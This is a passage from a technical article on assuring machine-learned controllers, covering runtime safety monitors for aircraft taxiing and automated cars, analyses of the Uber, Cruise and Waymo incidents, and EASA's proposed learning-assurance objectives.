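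A contingency manager then chooses among three commands, NORMAL, SLOW and HALT, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 25 knots (12.9 metres per second), 10 degrees off course, and can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 41 metres to stop and drifts 7.2 metres sideways. At half that speed, it needs 10 metres and drifts 1.8 metres. Slowing early therefore leaves room to stop later and gives the network time to recover, which may make stopping unnecessary.

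The team used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the component that selects a monitor, along with a proof that the code is correct. An assessor can trace the hazard of leaving the runway to a limit on the aircraft's position, then to the logic that issues HALT, and then to the proof, without examining the network's weights.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. Cofer shows the runs as before-and-after demonstrations in which the monitors intervene to keep the aircraft safe. The slides don't give the number of runs, the share of dangerous errors that the monitors missed or the number of unnecessary stops, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism can work but can't support a failure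 rate.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the runway's position is known and GPS measures the aircraft's position independently of the camera. But if GPS were always accurate enough to steer by, the aircraft would hardly need the network. Simplex is most useful when an independent measurement is good enough to detect danger but not good enough to control the system. A suitable monitor is harder to find when the system must avoid pedestrians, because no database lists their positions.

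*Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing also demonstrated a learned taxiing system on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

### Monitors that judge whether an input is unfamiliar

The braking rule and the GPS monitor each check a physical quantity directly linked to the hazard. A monitor can also check the controller's outputs, for example by rejecting a steering angle beyond a fixed limit. The confidence monitor instead estimates whether the network is likely to be wrong. It can be wrong in both directions, because a network may get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. SMIRK's autoencoder rejected many correct detections of a construction worker.

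In Cofer's design, a mistake by the confidence monitor has limited consequences. If it wrongly accepts an image, the network regains control too early, but the position monitors can still stop the aircraft. If it wrongly rejects one, the aircraft stays slow or stationary for longer than necessary.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) relied much more heavily on such a monitor in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. They trained a taxiing network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then ran it in a simulator with rain, snow and darkness. An autoencoder measured how unfamiliar each image was, and the aircraft braked to a stop if this anomaly score was too high. They counted a perception fault if the network's estimate was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.

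The threshold for the anomaly score came from a method called conformal prediction:

1. The team ran the aircraft 100 times in the new conditions, with a supervisor program that knew its true position and triggered the fallback at the first perception fault.
2. For each run with a fault, it recorded the anomaly score at that moment.
3. It set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the recorded scores fell below it.

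Suppose the team has recorded 99 faults and accepts that the monitor will miss 5% of faults. The monitor then brakes whenever the current score is higher than at least five of the 99 recorded scores. If the next fault comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five and being missed. The paper's general bound is slightly looser and gives 6% here. This argument holds for any autoencoder, but with a poor one the team has to set the threshold so low that the aircraft keeps stopping for no reason.

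In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting. Even when the team allowed only 5% of faults to be missed, the aircraft almost never stopped in a run without a perception fault. With a limit of 10%, it never left the runway. More than 80% of the stops prevented an excursion, so fewer than a fifth were unnecessary. Unnecessary stops can happen even when false alarms are rare, because a perception fault doesn't always take the aircraft off the runway.

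The guarantee has two limits. The team would need at least 1,000 recorded faults to guarantee that the monitor misses at most one fault in 1,000. The guarantee also holds only if conditions in operation match those in the calibration runs, and it weakens as they diverge. It therefore covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the team has already tried. If the team calibrated the monitor in rain, snow and darkness, it has no guarantee for a runway covered in wet leaves.

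Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, defined failure by its outcome instead. They approximated the set of positions and headings from which the network would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, and trained a classifier to recognise the images the camera captures there. The aircraft slowed down whenever the classifier raised an alarm. They report that this made the system safer, although no fallback can rescue the aircraft from every position, for example when it is already at the runway's edge and pointing outwards. The classifier is also a learned component, so an assessor can't trace its behaviour to requirements any more easily than the controller's.

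A related paper, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), tested two more common kinds of monitor on the same task. One learned to recognise images with a large prediction error, and the other compared the outputs of several networks. Neither predicted accurately when the aircraft would leave the runway. An error of 1 metre is harmless in the middle of a wide runway but dangerous near its edge, and a monitor trained only on the size of the error does not account for this difference.

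These studies all used simulated taxiing, and the researchers evaluated their own methods. The results don't establish a typical miss rate for monitors of unfamiliar inputs, let alone one that a safety case for a car could cite.

### What a braking monitor can see

The rule with the 43-metre limit needs a reliable distance to the obstacle, so the monitor depends on perception too. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers as *Synergistic Simplex*, obtains it from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional geometric algorithm processes the measurements. Its developers derived a condition under which it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

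y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Take invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres. At 43 metres, the guarantee then covers only obstacles at least 63 centimetres high. It covers a person lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, only within 10 metres. To stop in that distance with the brakes from the earlier example, the car may drive at no more than 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h.

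The limits of the monitor's perception therefore limit the car's speed. An assessor can check this calculation, which isn't possible for a learned detector. However, the car must drive more slowly, and the monitor also brakes unnecessarily because its algorithm detects objects but doesn't determine whether they are in the car's lane.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

The car's neural network usually knows where the lanes are. Safety engineers normally keep such information out of the monitor, since one error could then mislead both the controller and the component that is meant to catch its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is possible under certain conditions. They represent the driving software as a graph in which arrows show how information, and therefore faults, can pass from one function to another. Whether the monitor may use a learned function depends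 on how that function is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

- It may use an independent function, meaning that no path of arrows connects the two in either direction. The example is lane detection.
- It may not use an upstream function, such as a processing step that supplies the obstacle detector with data. One fault there could corrupt both the detector and the monitor.
- The design also excludes downstream functions, such as a planner that uses the detector's output. They would create a loop, which the proof doesn't cover.

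Perception Simplex guarantees safety when the learned obstacle detector fails, assuming everything else works, including lane detection. The monitor then receives correct lane positions, detects the obstacle itself and brakes, so relying on lane detection does not weaken the guarantee.

The designs differ when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone makes the car act unsafely, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error corrupts the monitor. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

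| Design | Probability of an unsafe action if both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety in this case. But the increase is marginal only if f₃ is small or both functions rarely fail together. If every lane error corrupts the monitor (f₃ = 1), Synergistic Simplex is no safer than the controller alone. For example, the network may miss a parked car and place the lane boundary too far to one side. Perception Simplex would still brake, but the Synergistic Simplex monitor would assign the car to the neighbouring lane and only release the throttle.

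The paper compares assuming correct lane detection to assuming working brakes, which every Simplex design has to do. This comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can verify brakes by conventional means. The paper also uses "independence" narrowly, to mean that neither function passes information to the other. The two can still fail for the same reason, and in the paper's example they use the same sensor data. The proof remains valid, but it doesn't establish how often the car will be in the situation the proof covers.

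Information also passes from the monitor to the controller. When the monitor rejects a planned action, it reports which constraint the action violated, and the controller can propose another. The monitor checks the new action and brakes only if that action is also unsafe. This is less risky than using lane positions, because the monitor checks every action before it reaches the car.

The team tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator by making the learned controller ignore a stationary obstacle. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with the obstacle beside it.

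| Design | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The team also assumed correct lane detection in these runs, so it did not test the case where the new design is weaker. In a second simulator, nuPlan, the team tested the information that the monitor passes to the controller. The car found a safe way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

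All these results assume stationary obstacles and working sensors. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also applies to obstacles moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### When one cause defeats both

The numerical argument for a monitor is attractive. Suppose a controller produces an unsafe output 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe output in 1,000. If the two fail independently, unsafe outputs get past the monitor at a rate of

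10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe outputs occur in fog and that the same fog blinds the monitor. The rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is a hundred times as high. Even a monitor that never missed anything in clear air would not improve this result noticeably. The shared failures determine the total unless they are very rare:

| Share of unsafe outputs with a cause that also blinds the monitor | Undetected unsafe outputs per hour |
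|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Confirming the monitor's miss rate of one in 1,000 through normal operation would be impractical. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 independent unsafe outputs without missing one. If the controller produces unsafe outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, collecting that many would take 30 million hours.

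Teams therefore create faults on purpose. Cofer's team used badly trained networks, and Bansal and colleagues replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. Neither kind of fault affects the monitor's sensors, so these tests show whether a working monitor catches a bad output, but they can't reveal a cause that makes both the controller and the monitor fail. Sinha and colleagues instead changed the simulated weather, which affected the images for both the network and the autoencoder. Their miss rate therefore includes shared failures, at least for the types of weather they simulated.

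Using different sensors helps more than using different software on the same sensor. In the taxiing system, worn or hidden markings can make both the network and the computer vision monitor fail, because both look for the centreline. GPS and inertial measurements don't depend on the markings. The car in *Synergistic Simplex* has less protection because its learned controller and its monitor both use lidar. A lidar failure could affect both, and the paper assumes this doesn't happen.

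Adelard's templates for safety cases give this problem a specific place in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor into an environmental guard that checks the operating conditions, a health guard that checks the system's state and a behaviour guard that checks what the system does. A side claim must justify why the guards together are sufficient. Fog that blinds two of them is a defeater for this claim, even if each guard has passed its own tests. To address this defeater, the team needs results from testing the guards and the controller together under the same conditions, because separate miss rates would not show how often they fail at the same time.

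### Needless switching and hazards without a safe fallback

A monitor that raises an alarm too readily creates a new hazard. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another. Collins Aerospace therefore made avoiding unnecessary stops an explicit goal of the taxiing system, alongside keeping the aircraft on the pavement.

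Monitors need very low error rates because they make many decisions. One that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly 0.036 times per hour, or about once in 28 hours of driving. If one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. That is 360 times the rate of undetected unsafe outputs in the favourable calculation.

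The team could require two alarms in a row before the car brakes. At 20 metres per second this delays braking by a tenth of a second, or 2 metres, which the team must add to the 43 metres. The rule may prevent little unnecessary braking, because whatever caused the first false alarm is often still there at the next check. A milder response, such as slowing the aircraft or releasing the car's throttle, helps more reliably because it does little harm if the alarm is false and makes a later stop easier if it is real.

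Every Simplex design also needs a fallback that is safe from whatever state the system is in. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, the designers could keep entries from an existing lookup table. Other systems have no such fallback. Braking is safe early in a take-off but becomes dangerous once the aircraft is moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway. Cofer lists the decision to abandon a take-off among the further problems for the programme. In sepsis treatment, stopping the drugs can be as dangerous as giving too much, and if a monitor rejects a dose, the doctor still has to find a better one.

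Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drone that loses its camera-based position estimate and has to land. In a simple design, the program looks for a landing path only after the failure, and the simulated drone lands on a road. Their method keeps a safe landing possible at all times. At every step, the drone plans both its normal route and an emergency route to a recovery set, a group of states in which it can stay safe without its camera, such as standing still on the ground beside the road. It slows down before the road and crosses only after finding an emergency route that ends on the far side.

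The team must therefore verify both that the fallback works once it has started and that the normal controller never enters a state from which the fallback would fail. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not the safety of the combined system. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, which would be a serious drawback for a car on a motorway.

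*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Much like the taxiing aircraft, it slows down above one dose rate and halts above a higher one. But halting leaves the robot in the radiation until somebody retrieves it, so the fallback may shift some of the risk to that person.

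Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose tracing monitors during operation by giving each one an identifier that links its logs to a claim in the safety case. If the robot violates an assumption, such as a limit on sensor errors, the claim that depends on it is reopened for review. For a learned controller, this could connect an unexpected alarm in fog with the claim that the controller and the monitor rarely fail together. The researchers have so far implemented only the part of the framework that applies before deployment, which does not include this link.

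## Automated-vehicle crashes: hazards without an adequate requirement or test

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could have acted as a separate monitor and fallback, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Investigations of such crashes show which step between hazard and test failed. For each crash, we can ask whether the developer knew of the hazard, whether a requirement controlled it, whether anyone tested that requirement, and whether the test resembled what happened on the road.

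### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road at 10 p.m. A woman pushing a bicycle crossed from the median where there was no crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the system reported no faults during the trip, so the crash is an example of a functional insufficiency.

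The software predicted the path of an object in three steps:

1. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal that was typical for the label. For example, a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions. If the label had just changed, it ignored those positions and started again.

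| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
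| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software recognised an emergency only in the last row. By then, avoiding the collision would have required braking beyond the system's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s² per second for its rate of increase. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in such emergencies because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent braking. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the human operator was supposed to take over, although the system gave her no alert. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

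The pause made the crash worse, but the late prediction had already made it impossible to stop in time. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 50 km/h. If deceleration had been allowed to increase by 20 m/s² per second, the limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. To stop completely within the original limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

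The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software were trained models. Object labelling is normally learned, but the missing goal, the discarded positions, the pause and the braking limits look like conventional design decisions. These decisions made an ordinary labelling error far more dangerous. Whether the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the woman's positions over the previous three seconds would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane.

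A requirement for labelling accuracy would not have fixed this, because a network can meet an accuracy target and still often change an object's label. A better requirement would be that the system must use a tracked object's earlier positions to predict its path, however the object is labelled. Engineers could test this by replaying a recorded track and switching the label.

Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. It trained its operators for this, partly with motorised dummies, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while the software was driving. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's speed only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman the car hit as one. Uber therefore covered the hazard in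 operator training but had no adequate software requirement to control it.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Repeated driving doesn't test a requirement that nobody has written, because there is no expected result to compare with the car's behavior. The number of laps is also small for a fatal hazard. By the rule of three, that many laps without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 laps with an operator able to intervene.

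The tests depended heavily on that operator for safety. In Tempe, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

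Volvo's emergency braking system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brake module could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

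### A second movement in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then moved forward, dragging her about 6 metres. She was injured but survived. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators.

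Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's findings. The Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision. Its sensors detected that the other car had hit the woman, and it slowed marginally a fraction of a second before hitting her itself. Three errors then led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop, as Fox Business reports:

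- It failed to detect where the woman was.
- It misjudged which part of the car had hit her.
- It was wrong about its own position.

The car could therefore make an emergency stop, but whether it did depended on what the software inferred about the collision. Moving out of traffic may be safer after a minor bump in a busy lane, but any movement can be fatal if a person is under the car. The software must select a response when its information is especially unreliable, because a person under the bumper is hard for the sensors to detect.

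The car probably relied at least partly on a learned component to locate the woman, but conventional logic is more likely to choose the response after a collision. A requirement for that logic could be that, after any possible contact with a person, the car shall remain stationary until someone confirms that nobody is under or against it. Engineers could test this by giving the logic a wrong point of contact or a wrong position for the person and checking that the car stays still. They would not need to foresee how the person got there, which matters because few teams would think of a pedestrian thrown from the next lane. However, the requirement would cause some cars to block traffic unnecessarily.

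It is unclear whether Cruise had listed this hazard or tested for it. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from the two published reports and describes Exponent's as a redacted root-cause analysis. The Quinn Emanuel report deals mainly with who knew what and who told whom. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes, it excludes the safety of Cruise's cars and the company's safety processes.

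Luu's notes also record that, by the next morning, Cruise's leadership and more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company did not disclose the second movement at a meeting that morning, and partly for that reason it suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The second movement mattered most for safety engineering because it was a separate hazard with a separate remedy. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" about the injuries and the breach of trust. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its staff.

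### School buses: a validated fix and further violations

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars after a media report about a school bus incident. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped school bus near students who were getting off, and continued past the bus's extended stop arm.

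Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains one cause of such violations. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the filing, this caused no problem at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way. In simplified form, two rules were in conflict:

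- IF a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, THEN remain stationary.
- IF the car appears to be blocking a priority vehicle, THEN move on.

The second rule already existed, but the new prediction method triggered it in situations where it had not applied before. Prediction software is often machine-learned, though the filing does not state whether it was here. If Waymo's records linked the prediction software only to tests of prediction, nothing in them would have prompted engineers to repeat the school bus tests after the change.

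Waymo reacted quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known violation with this cause, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | After "successful validation", Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |

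The fix prioritizes remaining stationary over not blocking other vehicles. Waymo listed 12 citations related to this cause, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, mentioned 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By late January the district had counted 23, and the latest violations had occurred after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Any of those nine that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

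An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 involved a remote assistant as well as the automated driving system. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

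Waymo's fix may have worked as intended here, because the car proceeded only after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Controlling this cause would need a separate requirement, for example that a car must not pass a possible school bus on one assistant's answer alone. Tests of that requirement would have to include the assistants and the images they see. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

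In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). However, only about eight weeks passed between the first known violation with the recalled cause and the completion of the fix, compared with almost a year between the fix and the new inquiry, or about 38 school weeks after allowing for holidays. If violations had continued at a constant weekly rate, more than 80% would have occurred after the fix, so a bare majority would be compatible with a large improvement.

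Austin's numbers also suggest an improvement, with 19 incidents in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two, which included the winter holidays. But incidents continued after the fix, so it did not remove the hazard.

Waymo's safety chief said its cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and outperform human drivers around school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. More recently, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation doesn't lead to a citation if there is no camera or police officer nearby.

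### Which link was missing?

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer know the hazard? | Yes, it trained operators for it | Unclear | Yes, by October 2025 at the latest |
| Was there a requirement? | None to expect people to cross away from crosswalks | An emergency stop existed, but wrong information prevented it | Yes, but another rule, and later a remote assistant, could override it |
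| Was there a test? | Many laps of the route, but no reported test of this behaviour | Unclear | Yes, Waymo validated the fix |
| Did the test represent the situation? | The route included such crossings, but laps had no defined pass result | Unclear | Not for every cause |
| Probably learned | Labelling the woman | Locating the woman | Predicting other road users |
| Probably conventional | Discarded positions, missing goal, pause, braking limits | Choice to move after the collision | Priority between the two rules |

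The last two rows are partly inference. Still, in all three cases, a wrong or changed output from the probably learned part became dangerous because of how the surrounding conventional logic handled it. Ordinary traceability still works for that logic. A reviewer can read a rule that discards an object's earlier positions and ask which requirement it implements. Engineers also know roughly what kinds of error a perception network makes, so they can feed those errors into the logic and check the result. Improving the network is worthwhile too, but engineers could have found these faults without doing so.

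Waymo's example is the most difficult for a safety case because the links existed, from a known hazard and a diagnosed cause to a changed rule and a successful validation. The recall filing does not describe the validation, so an outsider can't tell how many buses, light patterns or directions of approach it included. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin school district in December, after the fix was complete, to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo may have done this because its earlier tests did not include enough patterns and conditions, or it may just have wanted more data.

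### No rates and few developer records

Investigators select failures to study. The NTSB examined the Tempe crash because somebody died, so its report can't show how often Uber's software predicted a crossing correctly. The school-bus data are selective too. Austin's count depends on cameras on its buses, so a district without them might report no violations.

Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers requires a violation rate for each group. Waymo's safety chief said human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's school buses, but people drive far more cars there than Waymo does. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. These counts show that the violation is common among drivers in general, but not which group commits it more often per bus encountered.

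In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA requests the number of times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, which is the missing denominator for an incident rate. It also requests every relevant test with its metrics and criteria, every design change with its reason, the rules for remote assistants, and the causes of each incident. Those records would document most of the chain from hazard to test. Developers rarely publish such records, and a recall filing can describe a test campaign in only two words.

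It is sometimes unclear what requirement, if any, was missing. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact, and that Waymo's model predicts an impact at about 23 km/h for an attentive human driver. The braking may have met its requirement. But NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off times. A lower speed there might have prevented the collision, and Waymo's comparison doesn't test this because it starts at 27 km/h.

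### Putting incidents back into the hazard list

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had addressed several of the missing links:

| Fault in the crash | Change |
|---|---|
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Crossing anywhere is a possible goal |
| Earlier positions ignored after a new label | Positions kept when the label changes |
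| One-second pause, and no hard braking merely to reduce an impact | Pause removed, and hard braking allowed to make an unavoidable crash less severe |
| Volvo's emergency brake switched off | Brake active, with a different frequency for Uber's radar |
| One operator, rarely checked | Two operators, and a camera that detects inattention |

Uber also created a separate safety department and simulated the crash with new software. In the simulation, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted her path and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation is useful as a regression test, which checks whether an old fault has returned. But the new software labelled her correctly from a long distance, so the simulation hardly tested what happens when the label keeps changing. A stronger test would vary her speed, clothing and direction,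 and introduce labelling errors.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at up to 40 km/h on a single one-mile loop, where sudden braking is needed less often. The result therefore doesn't show that the change would have been acceptable at 72 km/h in Tempe.

Crashes alone are a poor source for a hazard list. Before Tempe, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the software driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. Signs of the hazard appeared in the operators' routine encounters with people crossing the road. A team could learn more from such encounters if operators recorded each one and engineers checked what the software had predicted, even when nothing went wrong. Waymo did something similar when its monitoring found the September violation without a citation.

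The school bus violations also show why a hazard should stay open after a team fixes one cause. The hazard list should have an entry for "the car passes a stopped school bus" and, below it, separate causes for the conflict between rules, a wrong remote answer and a failure to recognise the lights. Each cause needs its own requirement and test. The team should also measure how often the hazard occurs in operation, because there may be causes that nobody has listed.

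Checking such a rate would not take long. Suppose Waymo's fleet encounters 3,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passed one in 2,000 before a fix. If Waymo detected every violation, two weeks of driving with 6,000 independent encounters and no violations would show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate after the fix is below one in 2,000. A single violation would extend the test, and every major software release would require a new test.

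Until the evidence is available, a developer can also narrow the operational design domain. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026, according to NHTSA's letter on each recall. One fault could make cars drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. The other fault could take cars into closed motorway construction zones, so Waymo restricted motorway driving.

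The equivalent for school buses would have been to stop driving in Austin at pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district requested. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it considered its software fixes sufficient. Violations continued, so a temporary halt would have been safer. Waymo would have lost a few hours' service on school days, but the halt would have removed most of the exposure in Austin while the company looked for the remaining causes.

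## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask for

Rules could require developers to show an assessor much more than Waymo disclosed in its recall filing. Regulators and industry committees have been writing rules and standards for learned components in aircraft and cars, but few are binding yet. Some are proposals that a regulator can still change. Others are voluntary standards, which companies follow mainly because an authority, a customer or a court may expect them to.

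### Learning assurance in European aviation

In conventional avionics, confidence in software comes from development assurance, the chain of requirements, code and tests in DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" for machine-learned components. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises to new data and is robust. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on unseen operational data.

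Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, sets out detailed objectives as guidance, not law. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises these objectives. All three work for aerospace companies with an interest in getting learned systems approved. The equivalents in the last column below are approximate.

| What the developer must show | Objective | Nearest equivalent in conventional software |
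|---|---|---|
| The data meet written requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels | DM-07, DM-08 | Low-level requirements |
| The model reaches its performance targets on independent data | LM-02, LM-05 | Tests based on requirements |
| There is a numerical limit on the model's error on new data | LM-04 | Reasoning from the code to untested inputs |
| The training environment is known, and qualified if the developer relies on it as evidence | LM-03 | Qualification of development tools |
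| Converting the model for the aircraft's computer does not make it worse | LM-06 | Checks on the compiled program |

Developers must also document every step from the raw data to the delivered model, so that an engineer can trace a fault to the data and settings used to build that version. Aravantinos and Diehl similarly suggested tracing the versions of a network instead of its weights.

DO-178C applies unchanged to the hand-written code that runs the model, so that code still needs structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues agree that this coverage is of no use for the model itself.

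### From the operating domain to the data

Under learning assurance, the learned component has its own operational design domain, separate from that of the aircraft. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe this domain by the parameters of the data, and explain that developers of self-driving cars usually use scenarios instead. For a taxiing network, a parameter might be "time of day, from 06:00 to 18:00", while a scenario might be "landing late on a sunny afternoon".

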